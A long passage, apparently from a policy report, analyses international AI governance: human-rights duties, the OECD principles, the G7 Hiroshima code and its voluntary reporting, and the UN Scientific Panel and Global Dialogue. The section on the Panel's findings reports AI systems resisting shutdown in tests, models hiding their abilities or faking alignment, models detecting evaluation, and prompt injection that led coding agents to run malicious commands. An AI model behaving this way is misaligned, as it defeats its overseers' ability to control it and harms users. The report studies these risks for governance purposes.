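Climate cases are the closest test of such a duty, because they also concern future harm on a vast scale. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about global warming, which exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because Switzerland had set no quantified limit on its future emissions, such as a carbon budget, and had missed an earlier target.

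The Court's approach to causation would help a claimant in an AI case. It was enough that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, even if Swiss action alone would not have prevented it. Under that test, a government could not defend its inaction simply by pointing to developers in other countries. Causation may even be easier to show for AI than for climate change, since a few companies build the frontier models while every country emits greenhouse gases.

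In other respects the judgment is less helpful. The Court based the violation on the right to private and family life and did not rule separately on the right to life. It could rely on the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments had accepted, and it stressed that climate change needed its own approach. There is no agreed estimate of catastrophic risk from AI and no equivalent of a carbon budget. The UN's new scientific panel on AI might eventually provide a shared assessment, but courts have little comparable evidence today.

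In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ found that customary law obliges states to prevent significant harm to the environment, including by exercising due diligence in regulating private companies. It treated precaution as part of that diligence. A state that fails to act can be responsible for a breach of international law. The opinion is not binding, but it carries great authority, and the customary duty it describes also applies to the United States and China. A claimant using it against a frontier developer's government would still have to persuade a court to extend an environmental duty to a different kind of danger.

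*Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) supports Druzin and colleagues' argument less than they suggest. They point out that the Human Rights Committee considered threats to life from rising seas 10 to 15 years in the future. But the Committee did not find a violation of the right to life, because it reasoned that Australia still had time to protect or relocate the Torres Strait Islanders who had complained. It found that Australia had breached other rights of theirs, concerning their homes and culture. Druzin and colleagues could answer that humanity may have only one chance to keep control of a highly capable AI system, with no later opportunity to intervene. That would distinguish the two cases, but a court would first have to accept a claim about AI that experts dispute.

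### Harm abroad and the problem of who could sue

An epidemic engineered with the help of an AI model could kill people far from the country where a developer trained the model. The Human Rights Committee says a state must regulate companies based in its territory when their activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life of people abroad. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) notes that this arguably widens the usual test of jurisdiction. Courts commonly ask whether a state controls the person affected, whereas the Committee asks whether it controls that person's enjoyment of the right to life.

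The European Court takes a narrower view of jurisdiction. On the same day as the Swiss judgment, it rejected a claim by six young people in Portugal against Portugal and 32 other states whose emissions contributed to warming there. It held that the other states had no jurisdiction over the applicants, and it declined to hear the claim against Portugal because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts. Someone in Kenya who feared a model trained in London would therefore find support in the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant, but probably not in the European Convention.

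Even where a duty exists, there may be nowhere to enforce it. The United States and the United Kingdom are parties to the Covenant, but neither has accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Committee. China signed the Covenant in 1998 and has not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is also customary law, which binds every state whether or not it has joined a treaty. This gives China a duty but does not create a court where anyone could claim a breach.

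The United Kingdom is probably the most exposed of the three to a lawsuit. Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, and people in the country can rely on the European Convention in British courts before going to the European Court. But in the Swiss case the Court required individual applicants to show intense exposure to harm and a pressing need for personal protection, and none of them succeeded. A person would struggle to meet this test for a danger shared by all of humanity. The Court did let the association bring the claim, but for reasons it tied to the nature of climate change. A claim over extinction would also have to succeed before the harm occurred, because no one could be compensated afterward.

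As the law stands, a state that ignored documented evidence that a model could help someone kill large numbers of people would probably breach its duty to protect life. That duty arguably extends to preventing human extinction by AI, but no ruling that Druzin and colleagues cite establishes this. Even a successful claimant might obtain only an order to assess and supervise the risk, because courts give states considerable freedom in how they protect life. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work, but a purely voluntary scheme would be open to legal challenge because the European Court of Human Rights expects states to make precautions compulsory for those who run dangerous activities.

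### Negative rights as limits on AI systems

An older proposal would build respect for rights into the AI systems themselves. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, start from negative rights, such as the rights to life and property, which protect people from harmful interference. They leave positive rights, such as the right to education, mainly to governments. They argue that people disagree widely about "human values", but that international support for these basic rights already exists.

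Under their proposal, a convention would list the protected rights, and a body similar to a court would decide whether an AI system's action violates them. Developers would use its decisions to train AI systems to predict how it would rule on new actions. Each system would discard any plan it expected the body to rule against, so the body would hear only a small minority of cases. The system's goals would remain separate from these limits.

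Druzin and colleagues rely on governments to foresee a danger and regulate it, whereas Bajgar and Horenovsky want protection that also works in situations nobody foresaw. Bajgar and Horenovsky's plan could address developers directly, but only after governments had agreed new rules, so it does not show that a duty already exists. The plan depends on a system that can predict the effects of its actions and reliably obey its limits. They offer no technical solution for building one, and they set military uses aside. The pathogen model would raise a further problem for their court-like body, because the model would only give advice and a human user would do the killing.

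Druzin and colleagues agree that developers should design AI systems to respect the right to life, but they doubt that anyone yet knows how to do so reliably. They argue that if this proves impossible, states must consider whether continuing to develop such systems is compatible with the right to life.

### What rights bodies ask for

Human rights treaties place no direct duties on companies, so UN bodies have tried to influence them through the 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding. Under the Principles, companies should avoid causing or contributing to human rights harms, address the harms that occur, and try to prevent those directly linked to their operations. A company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe, or with those that delay would make impossible to remedy. A frontier developer that followed this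 order would put the pathogen model near the top of its list.

Since 2019, the UN human rights office has applied the Guiding Principles to technology companies through its B-Tech Project, which in 2023 published a classification of generative AI's harms by the rights they threaten. In 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights until adequate safeguards are in place. In Resolution 53/29 of July 2023, the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, asked for due diligence, human oversight and other safeguards throughout the life of AI systems. These demands are mostly suited to addressing harms such as discrimination and intrusive surveillance, and neither Bachelet nor the Council set a threshold for dangerous capabilities.

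The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has come closer to a safety-based framing. Alton (2025) wrote in *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights* that, while chairing the inquiry, he had quoted warnings by Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton about existential threats from AI. The committee's report of 14 September 2026 concentrates on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, it also discusses AI systems that can ignore or override instructions, and cites the OpenAI security incident of July 2026 as evidence.

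The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the press release for its report, that British law applies to AI mainly at the point of deployment. Regulators cannot test a model before its release or block one that poses an unacceptable risk. The government's AI Security Institute has no statutory power, and developers work with it voluntarily.

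Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* describes the committee's remedies in more detail. Developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to the AI Security Institute for testing. A new independent body could stop a launch or order a system's withdrawal from the market, and high-risk systems would need prior approval. The committee also wants Parliament to prohibit the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial superintelligence, that may be able to evade effective human control. The government would settle the details of the prohibitions after a public consultation. The press release's examples of prohibitions are subliminal techniques and the misuse of profiling or biometric data. It does not mention the ban on very powerful systems, so that ban was hardly the committee's main demand.

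Most of these proposals could have come from someone using a safety-based framing. They show that a committee concerned with human rights can propose tests before release and limits on development. They are weaker evidence for Druzin and colleagues' legal argument, because the committee asks Parliament to create new duties and powers. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), three lawyers at a British firm, also question in *AI & Human Rights* whether a single regulator could have the specialist knowledge to cover every industry. They said the government was expected to reply by 14 November 2026. The deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

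## The OECD and the G7: principles and company reporting

The members of the OECD and the G7 have agreed on a definition of AI, a set of principles and a code of conduct, but neither body has tried to bind AI developers by treaty. The OECD also runs a questionnaire in which companies describe how they manage risk. Supporters expect shared terms and published answers to change how companies behave, while critics object that nobody checks whether the answers are true.

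### How the OECD wrote its principles

The OECD took about a year to write its Recommendation on AI. In May 2018 its committee on digital policy agreed to form a group of experts, which grew to more than 50 people from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society. They met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee approved a draft in March, and ministers adopted it at an OECD Council meeting in May.

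The Recommendation has five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations for governments. Adherents accept both. The recommendations for governments concern research funding, infrastructure, regulation that encourages innovation, workers' skills and international cooperation, and none involves restricting a dangerous model.

The OECD sets no penalty for a government that does nothing. Its digital policy committee must report to the Council within five years of a revision, and at least every ten years after that, on how governments are carrying out the Recommendation. The last revision was in May 2024, so the next report could come as late as May 2029.

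The principles have also spread beyond the Recommendation's adherents. The G20 took them up in 2019, and its members include China, which has not adhered. But the G20 principles predate the OECD's 2024 changes on safety and, as Golpayegani and colleagues note, create no direct legal obligation.

### The wording on safety

Under principle 1.4, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle, including under foreseeable misuse, and should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks. The OECD counts planning, design and testing as parts of the life cycle, so the principle covers a frontier model before release. Unlike the Council of Europe's convention, it has no exemption for research. Governments may have found this broad scope easier to accept because the principle does not bind them.

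The 2024 clause on overriding or shutting down a system applies to undesired behaviour as well as undue harm. It therefore covers a model that acts against its developer's wishes even when nobody is misusing it, and is the closest the Recommendation comes to addressing loss of control. However, it recommends override and shutdown mechanisms only "as appropriate", and does not specify who must build them or require anyone to test them. A developer also cannot shut down stolen copies of a model or copies that the public has downloaded.

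Under the 2024 revision, developers and users of AI should also have safeguards against intentional misuse and against uses outside a system's intended purpose. This clause applies to a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The Council put it under the principle on human rights and democratic values, so one of the text's more useful safety measures is in a rights-based provision. Under the accountability principle, risk management should be systematic in each phase of a system's life. The examples of risk include bias, security, privacy and intellectual property, but not mass death or loss of control.

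### One definition in three instruments

In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it includes generative AI. The new definition describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, and systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

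The EU and the Council of Europe were then negotiating their own texts. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had relied on a list of programming techniques to define AI, but the final Act follows the OECD's wording closely. Its preamble calls for alignment with the work of international organisations. However, the Act makes some level of autonomy part of the definition, whereas the OECD mentions autonomy in a separate sentence about how systems vary. The Council of Europe's convention repeats the OECD definition almost word for word, and its explanatory report cites the November 2023 revision as the source.

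The AI Act uses wording from the OECD's voluntary text to help determine which companies have legal duties, which is the clearest evidence that the OECD's vocabulary has practical effects. But the OECD's definition of an AI system covers both programs that rank job applicants and models that can help make a pathogen, and it has no threshold for dangerous capabilities. The EU had to write a separate definition of general-purpose models before it could give their developers special duties.

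### The G7's code of conduct

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, after the rapid spread of generative AI. By the end of the year, it had agreed 12 guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations developing advanced systems.

The code is much more specific about catastrophic risk than the OECD principles. Under the code, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release. These risks include help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Developers should also protect model weights, the numerical parameters someone would need to copy a model. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) describes another of the code's actions, which is for developers to share evaluation reports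 and information about dangerous capabilities, whether intended or not.

This would address the pathogen model before anyone could use it to cause harm. But the developer chooses the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. The code is also less specific about some rights. *The Gender Code* (2025) finds that neither the code nor the guiding principles explicitly mention gender, although their general provisions on risk could cover harms to women like the rejected job applicant.

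Companies did not sign the code when the G7 issued it, unlike the pledges some of them later signed at the AI summit in Seoul. Since 2025, companies that commit to the code and complete the OECD's questionnaire can appear on the OECD's website under the Hiroshima Process brand.

### What companies are asked

In March 2024 the G7 committed itself to developing ways to monitor voluntary use of the code, with the OECD's help. Seventeen organisations advised on the reporting framework, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and OpenAI. After a pilot, the OECD launched it on 7 February 2025 with 39 questions in seven sections:

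1. How the organisation identifies and evaluates risks.
2. How it manages risks and protects information.
3. What it publishes about its systems' abilities and limits.
4. How it governs itself and handles incidents.
5. How it tells people that content comes from AI.
6. What safety research it supports.
7. How its work serves wider human interests.

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework is for "advanced" AI, but the OECD defines this in almost the same terms as AI in general. Organisations can also choose whether to report on particular models or on company-wide practices, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

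The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It has separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or deploy AI, and it takes account of AI agents. The OECD (2026) also wanted to make reporting easier for small and medium-sized companies.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* provides for little verification of what organisations report. Organisations must attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance. The OECD may remove an organisation from the branded list if its conduct contradicts its report, but someone would first have to discover the contradiction.

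### Who has answered

Organisations published 25 reports in 2025 and 35 more between 2 October and 19 November 2026, according to the OECD's list at the end of November. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years. The list includes no reports from Meta, xAI or Mistral AI, although Meta and Mistral AI helped design the framework. Developers based in China cannot take part, because participants must come from an OECD member, a country in the Global Partnership on AI or a jurisdiction that has adhered to the Recommendation.

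The total is a poor measure of how well the framework covers frontier models. It includes repeat reports, and the participants range from OpenAI to the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school.

When version 2.0 came out, the OECD named 55 organisations that had promised to use it. By the end of November, only about 20 of them had published a report under the new version. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those that had not. Nine of the organisations that reported in 2025 had not filed again for more than a year, which is a ground for removal from the branded list under the pilot rules.

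### What the answers contain

The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* summarises the first 19 reports. Every participant described several layers of protection, such as technical safeguards, internal procedures and monitoring. Large companies often concentrated on systemic risks, including societal bias and large-scale misuse, while smaller organisations wrote about dangers in their own sectors. Several used AI tools to test other AI systems. The summary is a useful record of the practices companies claim to follow, but the OECD did not inspect those practices.

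Bogen and colleagues looked more critically at the first 24 reports, and also drew on interviews and a survey with 110 responses. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Most reports did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones. The reports described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other measures of whether the tests worked.

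Some developers of the most capable models wrote long accounts of their governance but were vague about how their policies worked in practice. Others gave short answers with links to documents they had already published. Links avoid duplication, but a company can change the linked page, which makes it harder to compare one year's report with the next. Bogen and colleagues suggest that the companies most able to answer in detail may therefore include less detail in their reports. They also blame the questionnaire, because many questions cover whether an organisation does something but not how.

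*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) reports on interviews with staff from 11 of the framework's first 19 participants. Many said that preparing the report had helped departments coordinate and clarify who was responsible for what. This is some evidence that reporting changes companies internally, although it comes from the people who wrote the reports, and eight participants were not interviewed.

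In the interviews, companies often meant different things by "safety", "quality" and "transparency", even though they were answering the same questions. Their answers may therefore seem more comparable than they are. For example, one company might use "safety" to mean preventing offensive output, while another might also include resistance to weapons misuse.

### A common format for AI incidents

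Public databases of AI incidents can help show what happens when company policies fail, which reports on those policies do not, but the databases' records are hard to combine. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares two of them, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. The AI Incident Database records who submitted an incident and AIAAIC records the sector concerned, but neither records both. Seven contributors submitted more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and one person submitted 23%. A rise in its total could therefore come from a few volunteers submitting more incidents as much as from an increase in harm.

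The OECD has tried to standardise these records. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, including injury, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of human rights. The definition therefore covers both a discriminatory hiring system and a model that helps someone attack a power grid. A related term, AI hazard, covers events that could plausibly lead to an incident, which could include near misses during the testing of a frontier model.

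In 2025 the OECD published *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a survey of reporting systems, describes the framework as a standard approach for different countries and institutions. A regulator could use it to compare its cases with those of another country. The framework does not oblige developers to report incidents, so governments still have to decide who must report, how quickly and to whom.

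### The six questions

| Question | OECD Recommendation | Hiroshima code and reports |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody in law; adherents make a political commitment | Nobody in law; organisations choose whether to follow the code and report |
| What triggers the duty? | Any AI system, whatever its capability | Work on "advanced" AI, broadly defined |
| At which stage does it apply? | From design to retirement | Before and after release; organisations update their reports yearly |
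| What must the duty-holder do? | Manage risk, guard against misuse and be able to override or shut down a system | Test for dangers, reduce them, protect the model and share information |
| Who checks, and with what consequence? | An OECD committee reviews progress; no penalty | OECD staff check that reports are complete; possible removal from the branded list |
| What or whom does it leave out? | States that do not adhere, including China; any threshold for dangerous models | Organisations that do not report, including Meta and xAI; developers in China |

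### Whether reporting changes conduct

The OECD argues that the reports set a benchmark and let companies learn from their peers' practices. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, find that G7 members' AI rules are highly interoperable. A common code could therefore help companies meet several countries' expectations with similar internal procedures. That would save companies work, but it would not show that the procedures make frontier models safer.

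Climate reporting offers better evidence that disclosure can change behaviour. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, cite research on a British rule that required listed companies to publish their emissions. Those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. But the rule was compulsory, and outsiders can compare emissions from year to year. The Hiroshima reports are voluntary and mostly descriptive, so they are unlikely to put the same pressure on companies.

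Companies may also say little about the most serious dangers when they can choose what to disclose. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The sample excludes several leading developers that are not publicly listed, and a company may manage a risk without mentioning it. Even so, a framework meant to reduce catastrophic risk should include direct questions about such risk. Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies state which risks they face and which measures address each one.

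Peer pressure also depends on outsiders being able to tell good practice from bad. When Ema and colleagues showed participants a sample ranking of reports, some objected strongly. The researchers concluded that simple rankings could discourage companies from taking part, and suggested leaving audits to a separate process. Their concern is reasonable for a voluntary scheme, but without some comparison a careless company faces little pressure from its peers.

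Such comparisons can be made without a single overall score. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turns earlier American pledges into specific criteria, such as whether a company publicly documents the capabilities of its main model. Outsiders can check a criterion like that themselves, but only an evaluator with access could confirm a company's claim about a secret test of its model's weapons-related capabilities.

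Political pressure has also been weak. France hosted the G7 summit at Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026, less than three weeks after version 2.0 launched. It invited executives from six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral AI, and the leaders discussed regulation and infrastructure with business representatives over lunch. In their AI discussions, they also covered incident sharing. They adopted nine declarations, including a call for a safer digital space for children, but Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process. Meta and Mistral AI had not filed reports, and the leaders missed an obvious opportunity to ask them publicly to do so.

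Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers consider good reports when they award contracts or funding, which would give companies a commercial reason to answer. They also want companies to disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined, who the auditor was and what they found, so that readers have a better reason to believe the answers. Under the current framework, a developer can describe its safeguards for the pathogen model without anyone outside the company confirming that they work.

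## The United Nations: resolutions, a scientific panel and a dialogue

The UN's 193 members include China, which belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7, and every other country where a company builds frontier models, as well as nearly every country where those models could do harm. Since 2021 its members have agreed on an ethics text, several resolutions and a Global Digital Compact, and have set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue. None of these binds developers, so their effect on frontier models depends on whether shared evidence and regular meetings lead governments to make their own rules.

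### What UN bodies can produce

General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations, although the Assembly's decisions on the UN budget bind member governments. The Assembly can also adopt the text of a treaty and open it for signature, as it did with a convention on cybercrime in December 2024, but it has not done this for AI.

The Security Council has much more legal power, because once it finds a threat to international peace, it can impose duties on every UN member. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, it required all states to pass laws to stop terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials and technology. A government could argue that a model able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen counts as related technology, although the Council was not considering such models when it passed the resolution. A new resolution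 on frontier models would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members, who include the United States and China.

### UNESCO's Recommendation and its readiness assessments

UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It is based on human dignity and human rights, and would help the rejected job applicant much as the Council of Europe's convention would. Some of its limits are firmer than any in the convention. Under the Recommendation, nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

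For the pathogen model, the Recommendation offers only a general principle that safety risks should be avoided and addressed throughout a system's life. It was completed a year before ChatGPT appeared and contains no capability threshold.

The Recommendation is not binding, but UNESCO's constitution requires each member to submit the text to its national authorities within a year and to report on what it has done. UNESCO also offers governments a Readiness Assessment Methodology. A national team answers questions about the country's laws, society, economy, research and technical infrastructure, then writes a report with recommendations, which might include training regulators or passing a data protection law. A separate ethical impact assessment examines a single AI system, usually one that a public body plans to buy or use.

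Neither tool tests a frontier model before release, though a readiness assessment could show a government that it employs nobody able to judge a developer's test results. The Recommendation also has little influence over the United States, which has the most frontier developers. The country was not a UNESCO member when UNESCO adopted the Recommendation in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave at the end of 2026.

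### Two resolutions and a Compact

The United States led the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, Resolution 78/265 of 21 March 2024. It is mostly about using AI for sustainable development, but it also encourages governments to promote testing and evaluating AI systems during design and before deployment. This provision would cover the pathogen model if a government chose to act on it. The resolution also calls on states to refrain from using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law.

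China led Resolution 78/311 of 1 July 2024 on capacity-building, which in UN usage means helping countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions to develop, use and regulate AI. The resolution calls for training, technology transfer on agreed terms and a non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase that clearly bears on American export controls on chips. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote. Each power supported the other's text, which it could do partly because neither resolution required it to change anything.

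In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement that covers AI, internet access, data and online content. Its main practical result on AI was a promise to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue. Governments spent most of the following year negotiating what these two bodies could do.

### Resolution 79/325 and its limits

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel's 40 members synthesise and analyse existing research. They publish one report a year, and shorter briefs on particular subjects when they think it necessary. The resolution gives them no right to inspect a developer's models or records.

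The Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society each year for no more than two days. Its subjects include safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity, human rights, human oversight and open-source models. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each session. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue from existing resources, and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to add voluntary contributions.

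The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. Speeches recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* show that supporters wanted different things from the resolution. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 (a large coalition of developing countries) and China, insisted on "robust capacity-building" and a real role in AI processes. Denmark, speaking for the EU, emphasised the Panel's scientific independence.

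Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI, a limit that widened during the negotiations. An early draft in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. The next draft applied the limit to the resolution itself. By the 17 July draft, it covered all the activities of both bodies, and the Assembly kept that wording.

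The UN General Assembly addresses military AI in a separate resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which excludes civilian AI. This division works better for weapons than for frontier models, because the same model can help both a hospital and an army. The Panel has accepted that it cannot study the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies when it concerns the military domain. It can therefore assess whether an amateur could use the pathogen model, but probably not whether a state's weapons programme could.

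### How the Assembly chose the Panel

Secretary-General António Guterres issued an open call for candidates and received more than 2,600 applications. UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed them, and Guterres then recommended 40 people to the Assembly. Under the resolution, no more than two could share a nationality or an employer, none could work for the UN, and all had to disclose conflicts of interest. The list included two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian. The members later elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who also leads the separate International AI Safety Report, and Ressa is a journalist from the Philippines.

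The Assembly appointed all 40 members of the Panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel, according to the Inquirer. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

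At the Panel's first meeting, Guterres said that its members serve in a personal capacity and are independent of any government, company or institution, "including the United Nations" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). Each member has promised not to take instructions from anyone, including governments. The Panel's secretariat consists of UN staff, but those who help with drafting answer to the Panel on the substance. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, have helped pay for the work.

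The complaint about transparency has some merit. The resolution required Guterres to publish his selection criteria, but not to explain his choices or publish the candidates' disclosures. It also does not exclude employees of AI companies, though it limits each company to two. The fear of authoritarian influence has less support in the Panel's work so far. Its report warns that AI lets governments monitor whole populations, and cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably. A panel influenced by authoritarian governments would be very unlikely to publicise either point.

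### What the Panel found about frontier models

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, about three months after it began work. The report presents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. It covers frontier risk alongside health, education, jobs, the environment and children's rights, and its conclusions on frontier risk are stark.

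The Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Current oversight methods cannot reliably detect a model that hides its abilities or only pretends to share its developer's aims. Some models can also recognise when someone is testing them. A developer could therefore test the pathogen model, find nothing alarming and wrongly conclude that it is safe.

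The Panel was also concerned that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, set their own thresholds for restricting them, and choose most of the results that government experts see. It concluded that without independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill. This conclusion supports the criticism of the Hiroshima reports, which have the same weakness.

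The Panel's most concrete evidence is about cybersecurity. In the spring of 2026 a frontier model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On a test that asks AI agents to reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Both defenders and attackers can use this ability. The Panel cites an announcement by Anthropic, the developer of one of these models, for the programme that gave defenders early access. Like governments, the Panel has to rely on the companies for some of its evidence.

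Agents are also vulnerable to attack. In one study, attackers who hid instructions in documents and code got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. For models with downloadable weights, the Panel found that the developer can do almost nothing to prevent misuse after release, since anyone can retrain the model and remove its safeguards.

The Panel was less certain about biological weapons. It found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop a dangerous agent, but that the size of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic remain poorly understood. These findings would not satisfy a government that wants proof before it regulates the pathogen model, but a government that accepts the precautionary reading of the right to life could argue that they document the kind of uncertain but plausible danger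 that calls for action.

The Panel cites the International AI Safety Report repeatedly, and Bengio leads both, so these findings are not independent confirmation of that report. But the Panel's 40 members come from every region and were appointed by the Assembly. Their endorsement makes it harder for a government to dismiss the broad conclusions as the view of a few rich countries or companies.

### Evidence without recommendations

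The Panel makes no formal policy recommendations because the Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works similarly. Governments that disagree about regulation can still accept a common account of the evidence, and the Panel expects this to protect its findings from changes in political fashion. Guterres contrasted the Panel with an earlier UN advisory body on AI, which did make policy recommendations, including one to create the Panel.

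The line is hard to keep in practice. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that AI agents are a change that "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. It also calls a UN platform one promising option for a continuous dialogue between governments, scientists and frontier developers, which comes close to recommending its own parent organisation. But a proposal to let a regulator block the release of a model would clearly exceed its mandate, however strong the evidence for it. Governments have to take that step themselves, and the UN expects them to discuss it in the Dialogue.

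### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 other organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. The UN also reports 163 countries.

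Before the dialogue, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. More than 500 submissions included a request for the process to continue after July, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* adds that over half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group.

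The rankings show what those who chose to write considered most urgent, so they are not a survey of the world's governments. A government that ranks capacity-building first may still want rules on dangerous models. But the difference between governments' rankings and those of the groups that put safety first matters, because governments will negotiate any agreed text and those groups can only try to influence them.

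The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. They identified four areas of emerging convergence, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Countries remain divided by unequal infrastructure, computing power, data and skills, and closing the gaps requires sustained investment.
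3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of the four is specifically about testing frontier models or keeping control of them, although the programme had a group of sessions on safe and trustworthy AI. The omission is striking because scientists had told the same meeting that nobody can guarantee control over advanced agents. It probably reflects what 163 delegations could accept more than a judgement that the risk is small. The co-chairs acknowledged that governments still differ over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

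Before the meeting, the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, had hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) had argued a week earlier, in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, that attendance would be a poor measure of success. They wanted a short list of priorities, with named people responsible for each, and regular reporting. A summary by two ambassadors does not commit any government to these measures.

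### Capacity-building as a framing

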